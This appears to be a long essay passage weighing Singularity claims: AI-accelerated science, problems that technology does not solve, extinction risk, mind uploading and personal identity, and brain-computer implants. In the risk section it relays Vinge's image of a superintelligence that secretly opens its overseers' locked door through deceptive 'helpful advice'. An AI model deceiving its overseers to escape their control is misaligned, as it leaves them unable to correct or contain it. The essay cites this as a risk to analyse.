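Amodei also counts discoveries per decade, whereas the table shows the time needed for one cure. Millions of AI systems could pursue thousands of cures at once, so many could arrive together even if each took years. A patient would still have to wait for the cure for their own disease, and the projects would compete for laboratories, money and volunteers.

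He also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics support this, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. If the variation among patients stays the same, a drug with four times the effect needs about one-sixteenth as many patients. Regulators can also act quickly when the benefit is obvious, and they approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. But a smaller trial is not always shorter, since measuring ten-year survival takes ten years however few patients are needed.

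### What AI had achieved by December 2026

The most impressive evidence for the second premise comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture, open since Paul Erdős made it in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) reported that AI had solved a few such problems by September.

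Mathematicians rarely have to wait for an experiment, so their field belongs at the bottom of the table above. Hall contrasts mathematicians, who can check a proof against formal rules, with biologists, who have to make a protein and test it in a living system to check a prediction about it.

Medical diagnosis also depends heavily on thinking. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before they named a disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, against 36 percent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. These results are strong evidence that AI can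 supply diagnostic skill where it is scarce. They do not yet show that patients live longer, because real patients may refuse tests or be unable to pay for treatment, and some diseases have no treatment.

The evidence about research as a whole is more mixed. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection.

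A growing backlog of untested hypotheses can be a sign of progress, since it means that scientists have more ideas. But suppose the scientists in a laboratory think of 12 hypotheses a year and can test ten. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 50, they still test ten, and their backlog grows by 40 a year instead of two. The AI has helped only if it also picks better hypotheses to test.

Scientists also spend some of the saved time checking the AI's output. Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. All these figures are the scientists' own estimates. Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, so the average saving among all scientists could be smaller.

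A randomised trial in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) gives better evidence of cause and effect. From March 2026 the company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists, who had not yet adopted such tools, two months of access to its programming agent, Claude Code. After six months they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. The trial probably understates what AI does for someone who would otherwise have none, because 35 percent of the control group also used AI for analysis, compared with 42 percent of those given access. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper. As in the survey, the early stages of research sped up, but finished results had not yet followed.

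Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which draws on 207,000 research sessions, also estimates how far the acceleration could go. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the report's economic model puts output in statistics and computer science at about twice the present level with current AI, and at most 15 to 16 times that level if AI took over every step that is not physical. Anthropic's economists call these scenarios, not forecasts. By the formula above, a ceiling of 16 would mean that only about 6 percent of the work in those fields is physical. Biologists and chemists do far more physical work, so their ceiling is lower.

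*Science at the Frontier*, a study for OpenAI by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), found that 98 percent of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the figure comes from 250 people who imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI. It therefore measures their expectations rather than what has happened. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell the tools that their researchers studied, which is a reason to treat the favourable findings with some caution and to take the growing backlogs and missing papers seriously.

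Technology could also solve more problems without solving the ones that matter most. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) found that AI tools increase the influence of individual scientists while science as a whole concentrates on a narrower range of topics. The scientists in the Google survey also reported a shift towards safer questions. The physicist Matthew Schwartz had a related difficulty when he let Anthropic's model Claude look for problems that suited its abilities. The work led to a set of tools for exact calculation, described in *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these uses were correct but of little scientific interest at first, and Schwartz had to ask experts in each field which questions they cared about. If this pattern continues,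 AI could produce many correct answers and still leave the hardest diseases until last.

### Problems that persist for other reasons

The writer Evgeny Morozov attacked the first premise in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He used the word "solutionism" for the habit of treating complicated social situations as neatly defined problems with computable answers. He argued that solutionists look for an answer before asking what the problem is, and that they try to remove things people may have good reason to keep, such as political disagreement.

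One of Morozov's examples is BinCam, an experimental kitchen bin with a smartphone in its lid. The phone photographed the contents each time the lid closed. Paid online workers checked the photos for items that belonged in the recycling, and the household's score appeared on Facebook. The designers blamed careless households, but they could equally have blamed manufacturers for their packaging or city councils for poor collection services, problems that a camera in a bin does not address. Morozov also worried that people who recycle for points may stop thinking about why recycling matters.

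Morozov was writing about internet companies, and an advocate of the Singularity can answer that a superintelligence would diagnose problems far better than the designers of a bin. This reply is fair when the designers have made a mistake, but less persuasive when people disagree about what counts as a problem, because intelligence cannot settle whose aims should come first.

Some problems also persist when everyone agrees on the aim and somebody already knows the answer. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen studied the Bengal famine of 1943, in which more than two million people died. He estimated that the food supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. People starved because wartime prices had risen beyond what rural labourers could pay. Other historians dispute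 his harvest figures, but if he is right, better farming technology would not have addressed the main cause, and a different policy on prices and relief could have saved many lives.

The history of smallpox shows how long the third premise can take to come true. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case occurred 181 years later, in 1977. Technology also helped to get the vaccine to people. Freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, and a cheap forked needle let health workers vaccinate people after very little training. Amodei expects more help of this kind, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine that would spare health workers from treating the same person repeatedly.

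He is less confident about distribution than about invention. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he contrasts average output of about $2,000 per person in sub-Saharan Africa with $75,000 in the United States, and he names corruption, weak institutions and people's refusal of useful treatments as obstacles. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, but only with a huge effort from governments, charities and companies. This hopeful forecast supports only the weak version of the claim, because half of the benefits would still be missing and the rest would depend on that effort.

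War and oppression are even harder to solve with technology. Amodei sees "no strong reason to believe" that AI will favour peace and democracy as he expects it to favour health. Unlike a disease, an enemy in a war can also use AI, and a dictator can use it for propaganda and surveillance. Solving these problems requires agreement, which greater intelligence on both sides does not necessarily produce.

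The usual reply is that abundance leaves people with less to fight over. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, and the journalist Steven Kotler make this case in *Abundance* (2012). Their opening example is aluminium, which was once more precious than gold because it was hard to separate from its ore. Electrolysis then made it so cheap that people now throw it away. They think technology can do the same for energy, water and food. Amodei similarly argues that cheap clean energy and carbon removal would make many objections to climate policy irrelevant. He also thinks prosperity favours democracy, because people whose other needs are met tend to want more say in how they live, though he calls the historical link between the two "a very loose trend".

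The reply works well when people want more of the same thing. Two countries have less reason to quarrel over a river once both can desalinate seawater cheaply. The reply fails for what the economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called positional goods, whose value depends on other people not having them. No invention can give everyone the best view in the city or make two rivals president at once. Abundance also does little for people who object to what others do. Meat grown from cells could in principle satisfy both people who want to eat meat and people who do not want animals to die for it, but Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024, although no one would have been required to eat it.

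### Whether the new problems would be smaller

The fourth premise has respectable historical support. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. Refrigeration is now safer than it was in 1930, and the ozone layer is recovering. But this outcome depended on a treaty as well as substitute chemicals, so the case fits the weak version of the claim better than the strong one.

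It also depended on having time to notice the mistake. A simple comparison shows why that matters for superintelligence. Let B be the benefit if things go well, L the loss if they end in disaster, and p the probability of disaster. The expected result is positive only if

(1 − p) × B > p × L

which is the same as p < B / (B + L). If human extinction would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, the probability of extinction has to be below 1 percent. The ratio of 99 is only an illustration, and people who think mainly of their own chance of a cure may choose a much lower one. Anyone who makes the comparison must also be able to say something about life after the Singularity, which the strong unpredictability claim rules out.

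Past success cannot show that p is small. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, no one would be left to study the historical record, so any record people can study will show that humanity survived, however dangerous earlier inventions were.

Kurzweil admits that engineered viruses, self-copying nanotechnology and AI itself could cause disasters. He expects defences to improve along with the threats, as antivirus software did alongside computer viruses. That comparison holds only if defenders survive each attack and learn from it. Vinge doubted that people would have that chance with a superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. While the masters thought for one hour, the prisoner would have 114 years to devise "helpful advice" that would secretly open the door.

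## Ways of joining humans to machines, and whether the person survives

Kurzweil's last remedy for death is to move the mind into a computer, and Vinge hoped that improving human minds with computers might be safer than building a separate artificial one. People call both proposals "merging", but someone could accept either without the other. The word has at least four meanings, which differ in what happens to the brain and who is left afterwards.

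| Meaning of "merge" | What happens to the brain | Who exists afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and networks | It gains no new parts | The same people | Vinge's teams of people and computers |
| Implants | It stays alive, with devices attached | The same people, unless the devices change them too much | Kurzweil's nanobots |
| Uploading | A computer takes over its work, at once or bit by bit | Disputed | Moravec's robot surgeon |
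| Descendants | It dies in the ordinary way | Machines that inherit human culture | Moravec's "mind children" |

The weak merger claim is that some people will extend themselves with machines, whether tools or implants. This is already true, since a few paralysed people control computers through electrodes in their brains. The strong claim also requires individual people to survive the change, which is much harder to establish once machines take over the brain's functions.

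### How authors move from one meaning to another

Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the highest score on any written intelligence test, and he counted this as intelligence amplification. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and he thought the internet and its users might together bring on the Singularity first. He then turned to implants. A link that carried only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous number of electrodes very precisely. By the end of the paper, he was asking what happens when minds can copy and merge "pieces of ego". Because the term "intelligence amplification" covers this whole range, a reader who agrees that a workstation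 makes its user more capable may not notice that copying a self is a different kind of proposal.

Kurzweil's best-known version of the merger is an implant. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects nanobots (microscopic robots) to connect the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. But in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, the philosopher Weir (2024) quotes Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that the biological part of human intelligence "will become of increasingly little consequence". If a device did nearly all of someone's thinking, the brain's death would hardly affect what the whole system does, so the implant would amount to an upload.

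Kurzweil also switches between discussing implants and discussing descendants. In *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, he treats machines with copied brain designs and people with nanobots in their heads as parts of a single process. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) printed his views under the question of whether people can merge their brains with AI. He talked about machines that already have language and purpose, and said that because people created them, they are "a way of us expanding who we are". These machines run without the people who built them, so they are descendants, and his remark does not concern anyone's brain.

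In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) first describes robot descendants that gradually catch up with people. He admits that a long life would be disappointing if people spent it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while the machines explained their discoveries in baby talk. Genetic engineering would not help enough, he argues, because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times per second and he doubts that anyone could bring them near the speed of computer parts. A brain transplanted into a robot body would have the same limit, so anyone who wanted to keep up would have to move their mind out of the brain, by uploading it.

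### Moravec's robot surgeon

The patient in *After Life* is awake throughout the six-step operation, with only the skull anaesthetised. A computer powerful enough to run a human mind stands beside the operating table.

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the signals that pass between neurons.
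2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and gives it the same inputs as the living tissue. The surgeon then adjusts the program until its outputs match those of the tissue almost perfectly.
3. The patient receives a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the tissue and send the program's outputs to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases the button and should notice no difference.
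4. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the layer of tissue.
5. The hand sinks to the next layer, and the surgeon repeats the process until the skull is empty. The patient never loses consciousness.
6. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and the old body dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient wakes in a robot body of their own choosing.

A review of *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books called this one of Moravec's "more horrific passages" and noted that he evidently meant it to be reassuring.

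In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec describes gentler methods for people who are squeamish. In one, a surgeon cuts the bundle of nerves connecting the two halves of the brain and wires a computer into the gap. The computer passes messages between the halves, learns to think like both, and takes over their work as the brain fades with age. The patient gradually changes from a person with an implant into an upload, with no clear moment when this happens. In another, a person wears a computer that monitors everything they do, learns to imitate them, and takes over their life in a mechanical body when they die. This method is much less convincing, because a program could learn to predict what someone says without reproducing the thinking behind it.

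The surgery needs a computer that can do the brain's work. Moravec estimated how powerful that computer must be from the retina, which sends about a million signals to the brain ten times per second. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce each signal. He took the whole brain to be about 10,000 times as powerful as the retina.

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina

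10⁹ × 10,000 = 10¹³ instructions per second for the brain

Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, but nobody can perform the operation yet because no instrument can measure a living brain in enough detail. The estimate is also for a program that does the same job as a retina, and copying one person's neurons could take far more computation. Kurzweil says that efficient simulations of brain regions need about a thousandth of the computation the neurons could theoretically perform.

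Physics may also limit the copying of brains. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) considers it an unsolved scientific question whether this restricts the scanning and copying of brains. Chalmers answers a similar worry by saying that an upload has to match the brain only to within the random fluctuations that the brain already tolerates. This is a reasonable reply for ordinary behaviour, since people remain themselves through a fever or after a cup of coffee. But it assumes that nothing important to a person depends on the finer details, and Aaronson leaves open whether that is true.

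The button cannot detect the most serious failure, even though it seems to let the patient check that all is well. If the program sends exactly the same signals as the tissue did, the patient will say that everything feels normal whether or not the experience has changed, because those signals control the patient's speech.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, relies on an argument instead of a test. If machine parts could not support consciousness, it would have to vanish suddenly or fade away as they replaced the brain's neurons. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part, perhaps a single neuron, would have ended consciousness entirely. If it faded, some patients would lose their hearing or colour vision and sincerely believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both much harder to accept than consciousness continuing throughout. Fading is less absurd than it sounds, because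 people with Anton syndrome are blind and insist that they can see. However, their behaviour reveals their blindness, for example when they bump into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patients would behave normally.

### Whether a person is a pattern

Even if the program is conscious, it might be someone new. Moravec argues that it would be the patient, and calls his view "pattern identity". He contrasts it with "body identity", the view that a person is a particular body. He and Kurzweil argue for pattern identity in the following steps.

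1. The matter in a person's body changes over the years, and the person survives.
2. A person is therefore not a particular collection of matter.
3. What lasts is a pattern and the process that goes on in the head and body, so that is what the person is.
4. A computer could carry on the same pattern and process.
5. The person could therefore survive in a computer.

Moravec thought it likely, according to Coyne, that the body replaces all its atoms by middle age. Kurzweil (2002), in *Who am I?*, says this takes only weeks, and compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks. Both exaggerate, because some atoms stay for life. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2006) measured carbon from nuclear bomb tests in the DNA of neurons from the human cortex and found that it dated from around the person's birth. This barely weakens the first step, since hardly anyone thinks that survival depends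 on those particular atoms.

The third step is weaker because the living brain also lasts while its matter changes, and the argument includes no reason to identify the person with the pattern instead of the brain. Similarly, a river remains the same river as its water flows away, but a second river with exactly the same shape would be a different river.

Copying shows the difficulty clearly, because a pattern can be in two places at once. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider illustrates this with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. The scan succeeds, but he climbs out of the machine with the tumour still in his head. The android takes over his legal identity, and he goes to live out his days on the Moon.

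If the android is Jake, and the man on the Moon is also Jake, then the android is the man on the Moon. But the android can be awake while the man is asleep, so they cannot be the same person. Schneider concludes that having Jake's pattern is not enough to be Jake. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, as the man did when he walked from the scanner to the spaceship. If so, the android is an impostor, and nobody could survive by being scanned into a computer.

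Chalmers doubts that every object has to follow such a path. He imagines that Yale University moved to New Haven by decree, without passing through the places in between. The example shows that some objects can move this way, but Jake's case may be different, because agreeing to call an android by his name cannot save a dying man the way agreement can keep an institution the same university.

Moravec answered the problem of copies differently, holding that two fresh copies of a person are a single person, just as the sentence "I am not jelly" is a single message however many books contain it. The copies become two people only as their experiences diverge. Killing one immediately would therefore lose nobody, but killing one after a year would be murder. A recent backup would likewise save most of a person who died in an accident.

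This view is consistent, but it has an alarming implication. A patient who held it and sat up a second after the scan would have to agree that almost nothing would be lost if the staff killed him. The comparison with a sentence also leaves out what the patient fears. Burning a book destroys one copy of its sentences, which feel nothing, but the patient expects to feel something or to stop feeling anything.

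Kurzweil imagined being scanned in his sleep and told in the morning that his old body was no longer necessary. He wrote, "I may beg to differ". He reasoned that the copy was not him, so copying him and destroying the original would be the end of him. Gradual replacement would be the end of him too, because it also leaves a new Ray and no old Ray. But his body gradually replaces its own matter all the time, which would mean that he was constantly dying. He left the puzzle unsolved. In his 2005 book he still acknowledged the difficulty, but leaned towards the answer that he was "principally a pattern that persists in time", as Weir quotes him.

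### Gradual change and survival by degrees

Kurzweil's puzzle depends on the assumption that two processes with the same result must have the same effect on the person. Chalmers gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same work. Call the patient after n months Dave_n. It seems absurd that losing 1 percent of the original brain would turn Dave into someone else, so

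Dave = Dave₁ = Dave₂ = ... = Dave₁₀₀

and Dave₁₀₀ has no biological brain left. Anyone who denies that he is Dave must reject one of the equals signs. The surgeons could also work one neuron at a time, and then the critic would have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person.

The critic can reply that arguments of this form can lead to false conclusions. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, yet removing enough of them does. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees, and Dave gradually dies over the hundred months. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain would then be gradually killing everyone too. He is fairly confident that people could survive gradual uploading, but much less sure about a scan that destroys the brain, and says he would hesitate before having one.

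Other philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38 percent leaned towards the view that a person would survive a machine that destroyed the body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31 percent leaned towards the view that the person would die. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and Chalmers that asked about uploading itself, 27 percent leaned towards survival and 54 percent towards death.

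Dave's new circuits do exactly what his neurons did. Enhancements are supposed to do something better, and Schneider's main warning concerns them. Schneider, in *The Future of the Mind*, imagines someone who adds a chip for memory, years later another for the internet, and then one enhancement after another. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. Her argument turns pattern identity against the people who rely on it:

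1. If a person is a pattern, the person lasts only as long as the pattern does.
2. Radical enhancement changes the pattern radically.
3. Radical enhancement may therefore end the person, even if someone conscious and very clever remains.

The danger would be hard to notice, because the enhanced being would remember the earlier life and believe that it had lived it.

Chalmers replies that the original person survives if the changes come one at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the last. Children grow into adults who think very differently, and we don't think the child has died. This answer works well for moderate enhancements but has trouble with unlimited ones, because a long enough series of small changes could turn Dave into an exact copy of Napoleon, and it would be odd to say Dave survived as Napoleon. Schneider does not say how much change is too much, and if survival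 is a matter of degree, there may be no exact limit.

Treating survival as a matter of degree also has a drawback, which Weir explains using the philosopher Derek Parfit's work. Parfit rejected the everyday view that a future person either is you or is not. He thought that there are only degrees of psychological continuity, such as shared memories and intentions, and that people decide how much is enough to count as the same person. Suppose a company uploads you to one computer, and this counts as survival. If it uploads you to two computers instead, you cannot be both uploads, and neither has the better claim to be you, so apparently you do not survive. But the second upload takes nothing away from the first. Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" He concluded that people should care about continuity, but less than they now care about their own survival.

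Weir argues that this makes the position of many believers in uploading incoherent. They want to upload so that they themselves will survive, which makes sense on the everyday view. But they think uploading would work because they believe a person is only a pattern, and on that view, if Parfit is right, survival matters much less.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa replies that people should start to value continuity, just as someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is a solid with six square faces should start to value such solids. Weir counters that someone who treasures amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness has good reason to treasure it less after learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. Which comparison fits depends on whether people value their survival for the continuity it involves or for something deeper that may not exist. Chalmers leans toward the view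 that no such deeper fact exists and that special concern for one's own future is then hard to justify, but he finds the concern impossible to give up. He thinks that if people came to care about their future uploads in the same way, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival.

### Vinge's doubt about living for ever

Vinge raised a problem that would remain even if every upload were the same person as the original. He wrote that an immortal mind whose capacity never increased would, within a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. To avoid this, the mind would have to grow, and Vinge wondered what "fellow-feeling" it could have, once it had grown enough, with the soul it had originally been.

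A mind could keep having new experiences without growing if it forgot old ones to make room. But eventually it would remember nothing of its first life, and it would then have the same problem as the mind that had grown.

The uploaded patient in *After Life* shows how this could happen through choices that each seem sensible. The patient sets the computer to run a thousand times faster, so that a month feels like about 83 years. To make use of the time, the patient edits the program to put off boredom and enlarges its memory to keep track of longer thoughts. The patient also copies parts of other people's minds to gain their better skills. Moravec predicts that "in the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences" and expects the present meanings of life, death and identity to be lost.

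Vinge found this prospect troubling but believed that knowledge, memory and thought might still last. Moravec welcomed it, though he admits in *Dualism Through Reductionism* that an immortal can keep only "a limited continuity over the short run", and that death differs mainly in being more abrupt. This greatly weakens the promise that first made uploading attractive, that you and I could personally take part in the future.

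### When merging means replacement

Moravec writes that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on the human heritage alone or together with uploaded people, since the universe will reshape every survivor to its own requirements. This may be true for a civilisation in the very distant future, but it makes a great difference to the people alive when the machines take over, because some of them might still exist if people are uploaded and none would if the machines carry on alone.

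Both parties to a merger ordinarily become part of the result, but no living person becomes part of a machine descendant. The machine may know human languages and admire human music, but that does not preserve a person, just as a student who memorizes a dead poet's work does not bring the poet back. Moravec's comparison with children makes the outcome sound gentler, but human children continue the human species, while machines would replace the species as well as the individuals.

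Critics have long said the same of uploading. In *Uploading*, Filiss describes it as a process that destroys an individual and substitutes "a reasonable facsimile". He calls it perhaps the most perfect method "of wiping out the human race ever devised", though an unintentional one. His claim goes further than the arguments above support, because he assumes that a gradual upload would be a copy.

Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, applies the charge to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. In May 2026 Altman wrote that his company wanted to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them". Torres compares this with a 2017 blog post in which Altman said that humans would be the first species "to design our own descendants". Humans could either start up digital intelligence and then fade away, he wrote, or work out "what a successful merge looks like". He has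 suggested that the merge might begin with people becoming close friends with a chatbot, and told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that in its most extreme form people would upload their brains to the cloud.

In Torres's view, even a successful merge would replace humanity. Uploaded minds would have no bodies and would never age. They could share memories and personality traits so easily that the boundaries between individuals would dissolve. Torres concludes that they would be a new species, "digital posthumans". The word "merge" is misleading because it suggests that humans would remain, with something added.

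Some of these details are open to dispute. Kurzweil expects uploaded people to have physical or virtual bodies, because a mind without one "will quickly get depressed", and uploads might choose to keep their memories to themselves. Torres's argument is also about the species, while Schneider's is about the individual. If pattern identity is correct, Dave could stop being human and still be Dave, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly without dying. Moravec accepted that the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human", in a remark quoted by Filiss.

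Torres also expects the rich to reserve uploading for themselves. That is a guess about a technology that does not exist, but who would own the computers is a serious question, since an uploaded person could live only as long as somebody kept the machine running. If most people could not upload, they would be in the position Moravec found so disappointing, and other people's uploads as well as machines would succeed them.

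## Whether merging would let people keep pace with AI

People who have no firm view on whether an upload would be the same person may still want to merge with AI because they expect it to overtake anyone who doesn't. They think people who merge will remain useful and safe.

### The competitive case for merging

In 1993 Vinge called intelligence amplification "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain, so engineers who build on a working mind have less to invent than those who must first find out what a mind is and then make one.

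Kurzweil's version of the argument is about how quickly people can access AI. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he sees the smartphone as a barrier between people and the power of AI, and wants to merge it with the brain. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, similarly considers typing far too slow a way for a brain to send out information. At a Neuralink event in 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough connection would let them "go along for the ride".

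In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman argued that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will fight. He concluded that everyone should want "one team" whose members care about each other, and he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". More recently, Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* made a similar argument, that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without "the accelerated fusion of man and machine".

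All these writers assume that AI will surpass unaided humans. Their conclusion also needs three premises:

1. Ways of joining people to AI will develop fast enough to keep up with AI itself.
2. The human part will add something that the AI could not do as well alone.
3. The combination will be safe, both for the people in it and for everyone else.

If the second premise is false, anyone competing with a merged person can do better by using AI alone.

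### What implants could do by late 2026

A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Vinge gave figures of 100 bits per second for devices to help stroke patients and about a million bits per second for connections through the optic nerve.

The best-documented user is Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he uses an implant to speak and move a cursor. Its 256 electrodes record from the brain area that coordinates speech, and software turns his attempts to speak into words. According to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, he has used it without researchers present for more than 3,800 hours over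 two years, averaging 56 words per minute, and has gone back to full-time work.

Vinge's figures are in bits, so the comparison needs a conversion. Written English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. With five letters to a word,

bits per second ≈ words per minute × 5 / 60

| Connection | Direction | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
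| Harrell's implant, 56 words per minute | Out of the brain | about 5 |
| Ordinary conversation, 150 words per minute | Out of the brain | about 13 |
| Vinge's low-rate link for stroke patients | Out of the brain | 100 |
| Vinge's optic-nerve connection | Into the brain | about 1,000,000 |

Counting each letter as eight bits, as a simple text file does, would raise Harrell's figure to 37, still well below 100. Yet he can hold a job, so Vinge seems to have overestimated how many bits a patient needs.

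The speed of brain implants that decode speech has hardly changed since 2023, when Stanford Medicine (2023) reported 62 words per minute in research sessions, more than three times the previous record. That system got about one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary. Since then, the main advances have been in accuracy and home use, which matter more to patients than a few extra words per minute but do little to help anyone keep pace with AI.

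Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. Before that he moved a cursor with a stick held in his mouth. Neuralink reported that he reached 8 bits per second in a game of clicking on squares, while its own engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The implant reads the movements he intends and passes them to a computer. Any chatbot on that computer answers through the screen or speakers, as it does for everyone else. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance that shares its title with Altman's essay, therefore overstates what the device does when it describes him as having AI "fused right into his brain".

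Harrell and Arbaugh have each recovered part of an ability they had lost. Enhancement would mean that a healthy person could do more with an implant than with a keyboard and a microphone, and both cases fall far short of that. Vinge explains why enhancement is much harder than restoring a lost ability. An implant that restores speech can use brain areas that already plan speech. A fast connection added to the brain's existing pathways would need somewhere to attach, and Vinge thought this made the problem "vastly more intractable". He suggested installing the electrodes in animal embryos so that the brain could grow around them.

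The best results for sending information into a person also come from restoring a lost ability. In 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels, placed under the retina, let most of the trial participants they assessed read again after macular degeneration. If each pixel delivers one bit 30 times per second, the chip carries about 11,000 bits per second, or roughly 1 percent of Vinge's figure. The chip stimulates the eye's own nerve cells, so it avoids the surgery that Vinge considered difficult.

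### How many people have implants

Only a few dozen people have one of the newer commercial implants. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants when the US Food and Drug Administration approved its pivotal trial in November 2026. A pivotal trial is the large study a regulator bases its decision on, so the device is still experimental.

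Synchron threads its electrodes through the jugular vein into a blood vessel in the brain, which avoids opening the skull. Ten people received the first version, one of them more than five years ago. But according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), the company paused enrollment in its trial of the second version on 12 November because of a problem with the wire that connects the electrodes to the electronics. The company had found no danger to patients, and the regulator had not asked for the pause.

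A third company, Paradromics, began human trials in 2026. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant had used the implant to talk with her grandchildren in a live phone call. In 2025 the company reported a rate of more than 200 bits per second in sheep, twice Vinge's lower figure. But the researchers played sounds to the sheep and decoded them from the brain's hearing area, so the result shows how much the electrodes can pick up, not how much a person could deliberately send.

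Several newer companies want to avoid surgery on the brain altogether:

- Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, plans to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that Altman's own company OpenAI led an investment in it in January 2026.
- Subsense, which Kurzweil advises, wants people to inhale nanoparticles that a magnetic cap would then control. Oreskovic reports that it is still experimenting on mice, and that the cap it showed in September was a mock-up that did not work.
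- Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, as Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports.
- Aleph has used ultrasound to image blood vessels in a living brain through the skull.

Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) notes that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 percent of the brain, which is a good reason to try something new. Its ultrasound method could cover far more, but it detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural firing by a second or more. That delay would be a serious handicap in a device meant to speed people up.

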